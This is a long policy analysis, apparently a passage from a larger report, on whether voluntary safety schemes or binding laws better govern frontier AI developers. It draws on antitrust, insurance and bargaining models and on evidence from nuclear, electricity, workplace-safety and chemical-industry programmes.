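Competitors that agree to limit what they sell may be breaking antitrust law, even if they mean well. Six days after Amodei's 12 September call for a slowdown, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs argue that considering competition unsafe doesn't give rivals the right to call it off, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

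Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements like these. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the White House accord might work as the waiver, because it provides for regular meetings between the companies on safety standards. That seems optimistic, since the accord is not a law and does not stop customers from suing.

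The objection is much stronger against an agreement to delay new models, which directly limits what customers can buy, than against common tests for biological risks or a shared record of near misses. Those leave each company free to compete on price, quality and speed. An industry body could therefore do much of what INPO does without setting the pace of development. To delay releases as well, it would probably need a law like the one that lets more than 3,000 rival firms agree on standards of conduct through FINRA.

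### Who would control the industry body?

Incumbents could use a safety body to keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The planned standards body would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so its three founders could influence which rivals face it.

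INPO has attracted similar complaints. Devanney, who writes about nuclear costs, argues that the big utilities control it and have little desire for new competitors. He estimates that a plant's dues roughly equal its liability insurance premium. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups were refusing or hesitating to join in 2026. A voluntary body has no good way to get newcomers to join, even though an accident at one of their plants would hurt every member.

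Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs would keep out few competitors. Independent directors, whistleblower protection and public comment on proposed rules would limit what incumbents could do, and a supervising agency could watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands. The cost argument is convincing for companies that train the largest models, but weaker for developers that reach similar capabilities cheaply or give their models away.

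Leniency is probably a greater danger than exclusion. The big utilities wanted INPO to be strict because another company's accident could hurt them badly and gain them almost nothing. AI developers, by contrast, would be writing rules that slow their own products while they race each other. FINRA's history suggests that outsiders have to be ready to step in. A 1994 scandal over stock dealers' pricing led the SEC to require more diverse governing boards, with seats for the public.

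### How insurance could reward safety

Unlike a rival developer, an insurer profits when the developers it covers avoid accidents. It can charge a careful company less, inspect it before renewing a policy, and refuse to cover a model that has not passed certain tests. It can also exclude losses from reckless conduct, or leave the company to pay part of every claim. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, recommend that insurers, investors and large customers build safety criteria into their decisions.

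Insurance can also make companies less careful because the insurer pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its coverage creates.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster but could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, and its insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. A safety measure costing $300 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. This would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so society would gain well over what the measure costs.

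| Insurance | What the measure saves the developer each year | Does it pay for the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | No |
| $10 billion of cover, priced by risk | $150 million | No |
| $100 billion of cover, priced by risk | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion of cover at a fixed price | Nothing | No |

Only insurance with a high coverage limit and a premium based on risk makes the developer adopt the measure. But the developer wouldn't buy that policy voluntarily. It would cost $1 billion a year, while the developer's expected loss without insurance is only $200 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest.

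Trout therefore wants a government mandate. He finds that insurance has the most potential where companies cannot pay for the harm they might do, where competition pushes them to cut corners, or where managers are overconfident. All three apply to frontier AI. Insurance has more potential for catastrophes that harm outsiders than for everyday product faults, which customers already punish.

Whether insurers realise that potential depends on the type of risk, the customers, the insurers and the market. Insurers competing for customers may underprice risk, and a strict insurer can lose business to a lax one. Trout proposes that the mandate cover only catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers, like the nuclear utilities' insurer. A developer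 could not meet the mandate with an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then be policing itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

Private insurers would have difficulty finding enough money to cover an AI disaster. Thomas points out that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover the disasters that private insurers cannot, and charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. A fee that does not depend on risk gives developers no incentive to improve safety. For example, the fees that US nuclear operators paid for government cover depended on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more carefully did not reduce them.

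Pricing is also difficult for private insurers. Thomas notes that cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, partly because information about a company's security is private and soon out of date. They have had more success recently by requiring familiar precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. Insurers of frontier AI could probably enforce similar basics at the most careless companies. They would have more trouble pricing coverage for a model whose developers do not know what it can do.

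## The case for binding rules behind voluntary schemes, or in their place

Thomas's plan for an industry regulator and Trout's plan for insurance both need Congress to make developers take part. Two arguments support involving the law. The first is that developers will volunteer if they expect a worse law otherwise, so a government mainly needs a credible threat, such as a bill it keeps ready but hopes not to pass. The second is that promises can't restrain a race, because a developer that refuses to join gains on those that keep their word, so only a mandate would work and the government needs to pass the bill.

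### How the threat of a law sets what a firm will offer

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a regulator and a firm negotiating over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a cut by law. The firm accepts any agreement that costs it no more than the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes.

As an illustration, let a cut of q units cost the firm q², and let the law require 10 units, which would cost 100.

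| Chance of a law | Expected cost of refusing | Largest cut the firm would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | None |
| 20% | 20 | 4.5 units |
| 50% | 50 | 7.1 units |
| 90% | 90 | 9.5 units |

If the law has a 50% chance of passing, it would produce an average cut of 5 units, yet the firm would agree to cut as many as 7.1. The last few units are the most expensive, so the firm prefers a certain, moderate cut to an even chance of cutting nothing or 10. For this reason, Segerson and Miceli find in the companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), that a single firm and its regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both. A strong enough threat may lead to the ideal cut, because a firm that chooses its own methods can often comply more cheaply. If volunteering cost a fifth less than obeying the law, the firm in the example would accept all 10 units once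 the chance of a law reached 80%.

A regulator in a weak bargaining position might still accept a small cut in pollution, because an agreement saves the effort of passing a law. Lobbying can also change the odds that a law passes. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models a contest between green and polluter lobbies and finds that an agreement still emerges and is more efficient than the law would be.

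The first row of the table is discouraging for AI because, in this model, a developer that expects no law has no reason to offer anything beyond what it already does. The 2026 White House accord fits that prediction, since Congress was deadlocked and the companies reportedly agreed to rules close to their existing practice. But one case can't show that a stronger threat of legislation would have produced a stronger accord.

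### Free riding when the threat covers a whole industry

A threatened law would usually apply to every company in an industry, so each would like the others to do the work of preventing it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units. The government wants total emissions of 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms miss that target. Each firm earns $100 minus the square of the number of units it cuts, and minus any tax.

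| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A joins | Each earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| Firm A stays out | A earns $100, B earns $84 | Each earns $64 |

If both join, either can gain $4 by leaving, because the other will make the whole cut rather than pay the tax. One firm therefore ends up making the whole cut, which still meets the industry's target but raises the total cost from $8 to $16. Under a tougher target of 12 units, both firms might stay out, because a firm that made the whole cut alone would earn $36, the same as under the tax.

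One firm's extra pollution cuts can make up for another firm's refusal to cut, but safety work mostly doesn't add up in this way. If one developer releases a model that helps someone build a weapon, extra testing at another developer does nothing to prevent it. A government could address this by promising to legislate unless every leading developer joins the voluntary scheme. In the example, staying out would then reduce a firm's earnings from $96 to $64, so both firms would join. But developers would have to believe that the legislature would act because of one holdout. A company that expected the law to hurt its rivals more than itself could also stay out on purpose to trigger it. A law that applied only to companies that declined to join would avoid both problems.

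### Watching firms works better than giving them an ultimatum

A threat can get companies to join a voluntary scheme without getting them to follow through. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to police themselves when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Committing without an explicit threat of sanctions also made follow-through more likely, while facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

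This complicates the case for threats. An ultimatum probably attracts companies that mainly want the regulator to leave them alone, while routine inspection makes all companies, including their competitors, follow the rules. The facilities that volunteered without a threat may also have been more committed from the start, so removing a threat would not necessarily make a reluctant company committed.

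Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement. The facilities they studied already had binding pollution limits and a regulator that inspected them, whereas American AI developers face much less binding regulation and inspection.

### Electricity standards before and after 2005

The American electricity industry tried voluntary standards for almost 40 years. In response to a 1965 blackout that affected 30 million people, the industry founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains that NERC relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Utilities shared an interest in reliability because a failure at one can spread through the grid to its neighbours.

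On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. An alarm system failed, operators did not understand what was happening, and an estimated 50 million people lost power. The Washington Times (2004) reported that investigators linked the blackout to at least seven violations of voluntary rules set by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose lines failed first, had not done the recommended long-term planning. Shutting off 200 megawatts, a small fraction of the 61,800 eventually lost, might have stopped the failure from spreading if it had been done an hour earlier.

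According to FERC, many of the causes of the August 2003 blackout were the same as in blackouts from the 1960s to the 1990s. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) called "first and foremost" for mandatory rules with substantial penalties. Mitch and colleagues report that NERC had no legal authority to enforce its standards, that some companies did not fully follow them, and that it lobbied for enforcement powers. Yet the new standards NERC introduced in April 2005 still relied on voluntary compliance.

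That August, Congress made compliance mandatory through the Energy Policy Act. NERC then submitted 107 standards, largely its old voluntary guides in a new form. FERC made 83 of them enforceable from June 2007 and asked for more information on the other 24. Voluntary guidelines had "worked very well to a point, but they were not enough", NERC's Sergel told ElectricNet (2007).

There is some evidence that enforcement helped. Before 2005, most cascading blackouts began when a line touched a tree, often combined with poor training or coordination. More recent ones have typically begun with extreme weather, by FERC's account. But FERC is describing its own system, and better equipment may explain part of the change. More than 4.5 million people in Texas also lost power during the cold spell of February 2021, despite binding standards.

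The NERC case is stronger evidence about voluntary standards than about mandates. Utilities complied unevenly even though they had decades of experience, well-understood technology and a direct interest in one another's reliability. AI developers compete harder and depend on one another less. But Congress could make NERC's standards binding quickly because engineers had spent decades writing them, and frontier AI has no equivalent standards.

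### Can promises restrain a race?

The case for mandates is that the most reckless developer can stay out of a voluntary scheme. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested a compromise in which developers choose whether to promise to work safely, and only those that break the promise face a penalty.

In their model, two developers race through about 100 steps towards a large prize. Safe work costs money at each step. Unsafe work costs nothing and, in the main example, is 1.5 times as fast, but it may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. What happens without penalties depends on the risk of disaster:

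- **Below about 33%**, both developers do better if both are unsafe. They finish 1.5 times as fast, which more than makes up for the risk, since 1.5 × (1 − 0.33) is about 1.
- **Between about 33% and 78%**, both would do better if both were safe, but each chooses unsafe work because it beats a safe rival to the prize.
- **Above about 78%**, unsafe work is so dangerous that developers choose safety anyway.

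Han and colleagues then add promises, which take effect only if both developers agree. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Promises to be safe? | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-operator | Yes | Works safely if the rival also promises, unsafely otherwise |
| Punisher | Yes | Does the same, and also penalises a rival that breaks its promise |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely anyway |
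| Open risk-taker | No | Works unsafely |
| Unconditionally safe developer | No | Works safely whatever the rival does |

The penalty slows the cheating developer, for example from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, but punishing a rival also slows the punisher. In another version, an outside institution imposes the penalty, so no developer is slowed by punishing another. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most, and the model tracks which ones become common.

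Penalizing all unsafe work has two problems in this model. Penalties that are effective and take little from the punisher suppress fast development even where the risk is low enough that both developers would gain from it. If punishers lose a lot by punishing a rival, much unsafe work continues at moderate levels of risk. Penalizing only broken promises does better in both situations. Developers who openly take risks then prevail when the risk is low, punishers when it is moderate, and unconditionally safe developers when it is high. The penalty is essential, because developers who break their promises can survive when it harms them little relative to what the punisher loses.

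Refusing to promise brings no advantage in the middle range because punishers also work unsafely against a rival that refuses. That policy would be alarming in real developers, but Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety in a version where committed developers work safely regardless.

A more important assumption is that the only loss in a disaster is the developer's own winnings, which is why the model can treat a 33% chance of disaster as acceptable. If a disaster also did the public harm worth ten times the prize, the acceptable chance would fall to about 3%. The freedom to refuse is therefore much harder to defend for catastrophic risks, and a blanket rule is much less likely to be too strict.

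The model also assumes that someone can detect when a developer cheats and immediately slow it down. Real penalties arrive late, if at all, and a fine may not slow a rich company. The model also considers promises between only two developers. In an earlier version without promises, adding more competitors eliminated the range of conditions in which developers choose safety on their own. That result strengthens the case for some kind of enforcement.

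The argument against blanket rules assumes that regulators cannot tell risky projects from harmless ones, which Han and colleagues think is likely early in a technology's development. Legislators can reduce the problem by regulating only the largest developers or models, as the American state laws on frontier AI do, though size is a crude measure of risk.

### The demand for mandates in 2026

In the model, a promise encourages cheating if there is no penalty for breaking it, and critics see the same problem in the 2026 accord. The opinion newsletter AI Central notes that the 308-word accord has no enforcement mechanism and asks for less than any signatory had publicly demanded. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) had already argued that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant, and proposed NERC and FINRA as models for enforceable standards.

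Some developers also ask for a law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". It proposes annual independent audits, enforceable consequences for breaking the rules, and a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, so a developer could release a model that did badly as long as it published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

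Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to improve security at AI developers. They rated government-enforced standards highest for both security and likely compliance, and self-regulation lowest. A mandate can be stricter than a voluntary scheme, which has to keep its requirements mild enough that companies don't leave. But a mandate would burden industry the most, so Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend on how serious policymakers believe the risk is. The ratings are informed judgements based on other industries, not measurements.

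A mandate solves the problem of who joins and can add a large penalty for failure, but it does not make failures easier to find. In the model of joining and shirking, it raises the penalty, F, but does not change the chance of detection, p. An agency with a $10 million budget would still have to inspect some of the world's richest companies. OpenAI accepts this and would delay the compulsory evaluations until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

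### Do voluntary schemes prepare the way for laws or block them?

American state laws are good evidence that voluntary practice can become law. Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and 20 companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Anthropic later published a model framework for legislators. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, made the common elements of voluntary practice legal duties. CSIS compared these laws with other bills, the EU code and voluntary frameworks, and found four measures in all of them: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them.

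Voluntary practice also seems to have limited what legislators could pass. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after strong industry opposition, and CSIS finds no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. The California and New York bills both required outside audits at some stage, but the final laws only require developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept the audit requirement, so a legislature can go beyond common practice. In June, OpenAI endorsed annual audits nationally.

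Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, explain how voluntary action could instead block a law. When a firm cleans up a little on its own, the regulator has less to gain from legislation, so it puts less effort into passing a law. This weakens the threat of legislation and lets the firm negotiate a less demanding agreement.

The firm from the first example might cut 3 units before negotiations begin. The first cuts are the cheapest, so these 3 units could provide roughly half the net benefit of the full 10. If the regulator then made half the effort and the chance of a law fell from 50% to 25%, the largest cut the firm would accept would fall from 7.1 units to about 5.6. The public may therefore end up with less than if the firm had not acted early. In the model, self-regulation reduces welfare when the regulator then negotiates a voluntary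 agreement, and increases welfare when the regulator can only legislate. The harm disappears if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is rather than whether it passes.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House considered requiring the government to review such models before release, but its June order created only a voluntary system. The administration has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Congress to override them.

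However, the pledges may be a result of the opposition to regulation and not its cause. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements when political opposition has ruled out something stronger. The Trump administration opposed AI regulation from the start, and Congress was deadlocked before the accord. Showing that the accord blocked a law would require a bill that had enough votes until the companies signed. So far, the evidence that voluntary schemes prepare the way for binding rules is therefore better than the evidence that they block them. Electricity may be an example of both, since the voluntary guides supplied the text of the binding standards but may also have made it easier for Congress to wait through four decades of similar blackouts.

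A weak federal law could do more than a pledge to block strong rules, because it could override state laws. The White House wants a light national framework that does this, and OpenAI also wants federal rules to replace state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI's version would keep Illinois's annual audit requirement, but a version that kept only the requirements common to all three states would drop it.

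### Rules that incumbents already meet

The newsletter AI Central argues that the accord lets six companies write their own future regulations. The signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, and the accord suggests it may later make sense to turn its measures into law. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would then have to build what the signatories already have. AI Central reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also accused the leading labs of using safety to lock out competitors.

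The charge is partly right, because the state laws require little new work from the leading developers for now. It is less convincing about the laws' effect on competition. CSIS finds that American bills often use high thresholds for computing power, cost or revenue, which exempt most smaller companies. The large developers also fought the stricter proposals, including SB 1047, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted such rules as a barrier against competitors. Exclusion of smaller companies would become a serious problem if legislators lowered the thresholds without simplifying the requirements.

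For safety, the greater risk is that the rules stay at the level the incumbents chose. The electricity law partly addresses this. Industry experts still draft the standards, but NERC's board must have no financial ties to the companies it regulates, and FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to write one on a subject the industry has neglected. Even so, Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the industry's cybersecurity standards left out some recognised best practices. A regulator needs enough expertise to notice such gaps before it can order standards to fill them.

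## Do voluntary schemes change behaviour or enrol firms that had already changed?

Supporters of voluntary schemes assume that companies behave differently after joining. Sceptics reply that the members were already safer, so the scheme only selected them.

Frontier AI has too few developers and too short a history for researchers to tell whether voluntary schemes change behaviour or enrol firms that had already changed. Researchers have had decades to study the same question in workplace safety and pollution, where they can count injuries and measure emissions.

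### The safe worksites in OSHA's programme

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. OSHA publicly recognises worksites with exemplary safety systems and exempts them from routine inspections, but it still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. Three to five OSHA staff usually spend about four days at a site before OSHA admits it, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

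OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates* covers 1,006 member sites outside construction, whose injury and illness rates averaged 53% below those of their industries. The gap was 59% for cases serious enough to keep people off work or restrict their duties. OSHA credits the members with the whole gap when it estimates that these sites "avoided" 3,605 injuries and illnesses.

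But sites need a below-average injury rate to join, so members would have low rates even if the programme did nothing. Checking whether their rates fell as they prepared to join doesn't solve the problem, as Levine (2012) explained to a congressional committee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Suppose 100 sites with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods are useless. Over the next two years, luck alone lowers the rate at some sites and raises it at others. If 40 end up below average, those 40 can join, and their rates will have fallen since they adopted the methods. Including the other 60 sites would show that the methods did nothing, but the membership data leave them out.

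The injury figures are also unreliable. GAO found that 35% of the sampled sites with data had reported figures that differed from what OSHA noted on its visits. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury limits to pressure workers not to report injuries. If so, the reward lowered reported injury rates without making workers safer.

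Some members stayed in the programme after they stopped meeting its standard. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 236 of 1,834 participants (13%) had injury rates above their industry's average or citations for serious, wilful or repeat violations. Most remained members, and OSHA's policy let a site with a high rate stay for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates are one of many factors it considers, and that a site above the average is not necessarily failing its workers. An earlier GAO review of 30 sites where workers died between January 2003 and August 2008 found that OSHA let 17 of them stay in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate deaths.

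These audits are strong evidence that checking was weak, but they do not show that the programme fails to prevent injuries. Nobody had properly measured whether it does. GAO noted that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme, and that only 34% of sites had completed the questionnaire for a study OSHA commissioned. In June 2026 OSHA began requiring members to adopt seven core elements of a safety system, according to OSHA Binder's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026), but this does not provide the missing comparison.

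Levine could make such a comparison for ordinary inspections because California's safety agency inspected some firms in dangerous industries at random. He and two colleagues compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected ones. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The researchers counted insurance claims rather than the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which makes it seem that the inspection caused injuries.

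That study is only indirect evidence about voluntary schemes. OSHA rewards members by exempting them from routine inspections. If those inspections prevent injuries, the programme has a net benefit only when it prevents more injuries than they would have. The inspections would probably prevent fewer injuries at members' sites than at the dangerous firms Levine studied.

### Finding a fair comparison

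Governments rarely assign voluntary schemes by lottery, so researchers rely on other methods:

- **Matching** pairs each member with a non-member of similar size, industry and past record. It misleads if the two differ in something nobody recorded, such as how much their managers care about safety.
- **Difference-in-differences** compares changes over time. If members go from 10 injuries to 7 while similar non-members go from 12 to 10, the estimated effect is one injury prevented, not three. It misleads if the members would have improved faster anyway.
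- **Instrumental variables** use something that pushes a company to join but does not otherwise affect the result. It misleads if that outside push affects the result by another route.

Sometimes a scheme attracts safer companies and also makes them safer. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing safety. Those workplaces had fewer injuries than comparable ones before certification, which is a selection effect. Using matching with difference-in-differences, the study estimated that certification then reduced injury and illness cases by a further 20%.

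Results from Ontario are less clear. The Canadian province's workplace insurance board launched a voluntary safety programme shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms and a matched comparison group for 48 months. It found limited evidence of an overall reduction in injuries. Excluding COVID-19 claims, the rate of injuries that led to time off work was 19% lower in manufacturing and 8% lower at larger firms, but there was no apparent reduction in health care, construction or smaller firms. The rate was also 9% lower at firms that had progressed through the programme, but those firms may have been the most committed from the start.

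### The EPA's pledges to cut toxic releases

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme in 1991. Companies pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The reward was mainly public recognition. Companies reported their own releases to a public register, as the law already required, and faced no penalty for missing the target.

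The programme measured progress from 1988, three years before it began, so a company could count cuts it made in 1989 towards a pledge it made later. Other laws were also pushing some of the chemicals out of use, so the pledge did not necessarily cause a fall in releases after 1991 either.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, examined why chemical companies joined and how their releases changed, and concluded that the programme reduced pollution. Later studies disagree with each other about whether it worked. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, list four studies that found the programme effective and three that did not. One of the three, Gamper-Rabindran (2006), weighted the chemicals by their harm to health and found that participants in several key industries had not reduced their emissions relative to non-participants.

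Studies of 33/50 disagree partly because they define participants differently. A company could join without involving all its plants, so counting every plant as a participant dilutes any effect. Analysis by individual plant has found a larger reduction. Because the same public data support opposite conclusions, 33/50 is poor evidence for either side.

The EPA's Performance Track programme, which ran from 2000 to 2009, gave members recognition and a lower priority for routine inspections in return for promising environmental improvements beyond what the law required. Using surveys and case studies, Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash found that members were not reliably the top environmental performers the EPA said they were. Members differed from non-members mostly in their interest in dealing with government and community groups.

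### Responsible Care without outside checks

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. From 1989, the industry's main trade association required its members to take part. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, running plants safely and dealing with neighbours.

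The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the scheme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

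To test whether companies were following through, campaigners phoned 192 participating facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the scheme required companies to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question.

King and Lenox needed a way to compare companies that make different chemicals in different amounts. They did it in three steps:

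1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that companies had to report to the government. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold.
2. They estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size normally produced in its branch of the industry that year.
3. They scored each plant by how far its actual pollution was above or below that estimate, and combined the scores for each company.

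Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their branch, the opposite of what OSHA's entry rule produces. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed an effect in either direction.

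The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have directed public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the effect of Responsible Care, because the non-members were responding to it too.

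*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with selection more thoroughly. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then become a participant too, for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Researchers can estimate the effect of joining by comparing plants like this one with similar plants outside the scheme.

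Participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The method assumes that pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana. That assumption would fail if Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, which could explain the increase. It would also fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plants, but that would make the scheme look better than it was, so it can't explain the increase. The paper's earlier version found no average reduction in pollution, and found an increase only under some assumptions, so the evidence that the scheme failed to cut pollution is stronger than the evidence for a 15.9% increase.

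The results for accidents were different. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied the same scheme over the same years. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Using matching, they estimated only 0.66, which would be about 15% on the same base. Both methods suggest that the scheme prevented accidents, but the estimates differ fourfold, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

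A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A company that wants to avoid accidents can benefit from sharing advice with others even if nobody checks that it keeps its promises, but one with little reason to cut pollution may accept the improved reputation without doing the work.

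### When outside certification became compulsory

The trade association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but these were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. From 2005 it required every member to get a certificate from an outside body and renew it every three years. This change let researchers study what outside checks add to an existing scheme.

Li and colleagues compared accidents at 1,460 facilities, inside and outside the scheme, from 1995 to 2010. Certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. They suggest that companies already had good reason to follow the safety rules. Membership also no longer reduced accidents significantly in these later years, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

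Pollution may have responded better to compulsory certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the requirement took effect. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 draft of this research as evidence that members then cut pollution more than non-members did. A draft result deserves less weight than a published estimate, but this one is consistent with the idea that outside checks matter most where companies have little reason of their own to act.

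The environmental standard ISO 14001 had outside audits from the start. A facility that joins promises to run a management system that finds and corrects its environmental problems, but the standard doesn't set a limit on pollution. Potoski and Prakash argue that the audits deter managers who would knowingly break the law, and that the management system helps those who don't know what the law requires. Their analysis of American facilities accounts for the link between a facility's legal compliance and its decision to join. Li and colleagues cite it among the studies in which certified facilities improved, along with others that found reductions in resource use, solid waste and wastewater.

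### What the more successful schemes have in common

| Scheme and outcome | Did outsiders check? | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution, 1988–2001 | No | 15.9% increase (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) |
| Responsible Care, accidents, 1988–2001 | No | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) |
| Responsible Care, accidents, after 2005 | Yes | No significant effect from adding certification (Li and colleagues) |
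| ISO 14001, environmental performance | Yes | Improvement in several studies (Li and colleagues) |
| OHSAS 18001, injuries and illnesses | Yes | 20% reduction (Viswanathan and colleagues) |

Outside checks accompany real improvement more often than any other feature of these schemes. A 2008 review by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, which pooled earlier studies of environmental schemes, is consistent with this. Non-participants improved more than participants overall, and the gap was widest in schemes whose members monitored themselves.

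This is moderately good evidence that a scheme without checks can fail, but weaker evidence that checks make other schemes succeed. The schemes differ in many other ways, and companies willing to pay for an audit may be unusually serious about improving. The 2005 change to Responsible Care is a cleaner test because the rest of the scheme stayed largely the same, but the benefit of checking seems to depend on which outcome is measured. Most of this research also concerns American factories, many in a single industry.

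The contrast between accidents and pollution may be more useful for AI than any of the percentages. Everyday chatbot errors resemble the accidents because they drive away the developer's customers, and a scheme that only shares good practice might reduce them. A pledge to prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders that nobody checks resembles the pollution side of Responsible Care, which did not work.

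### Measuring additionality among AI developers

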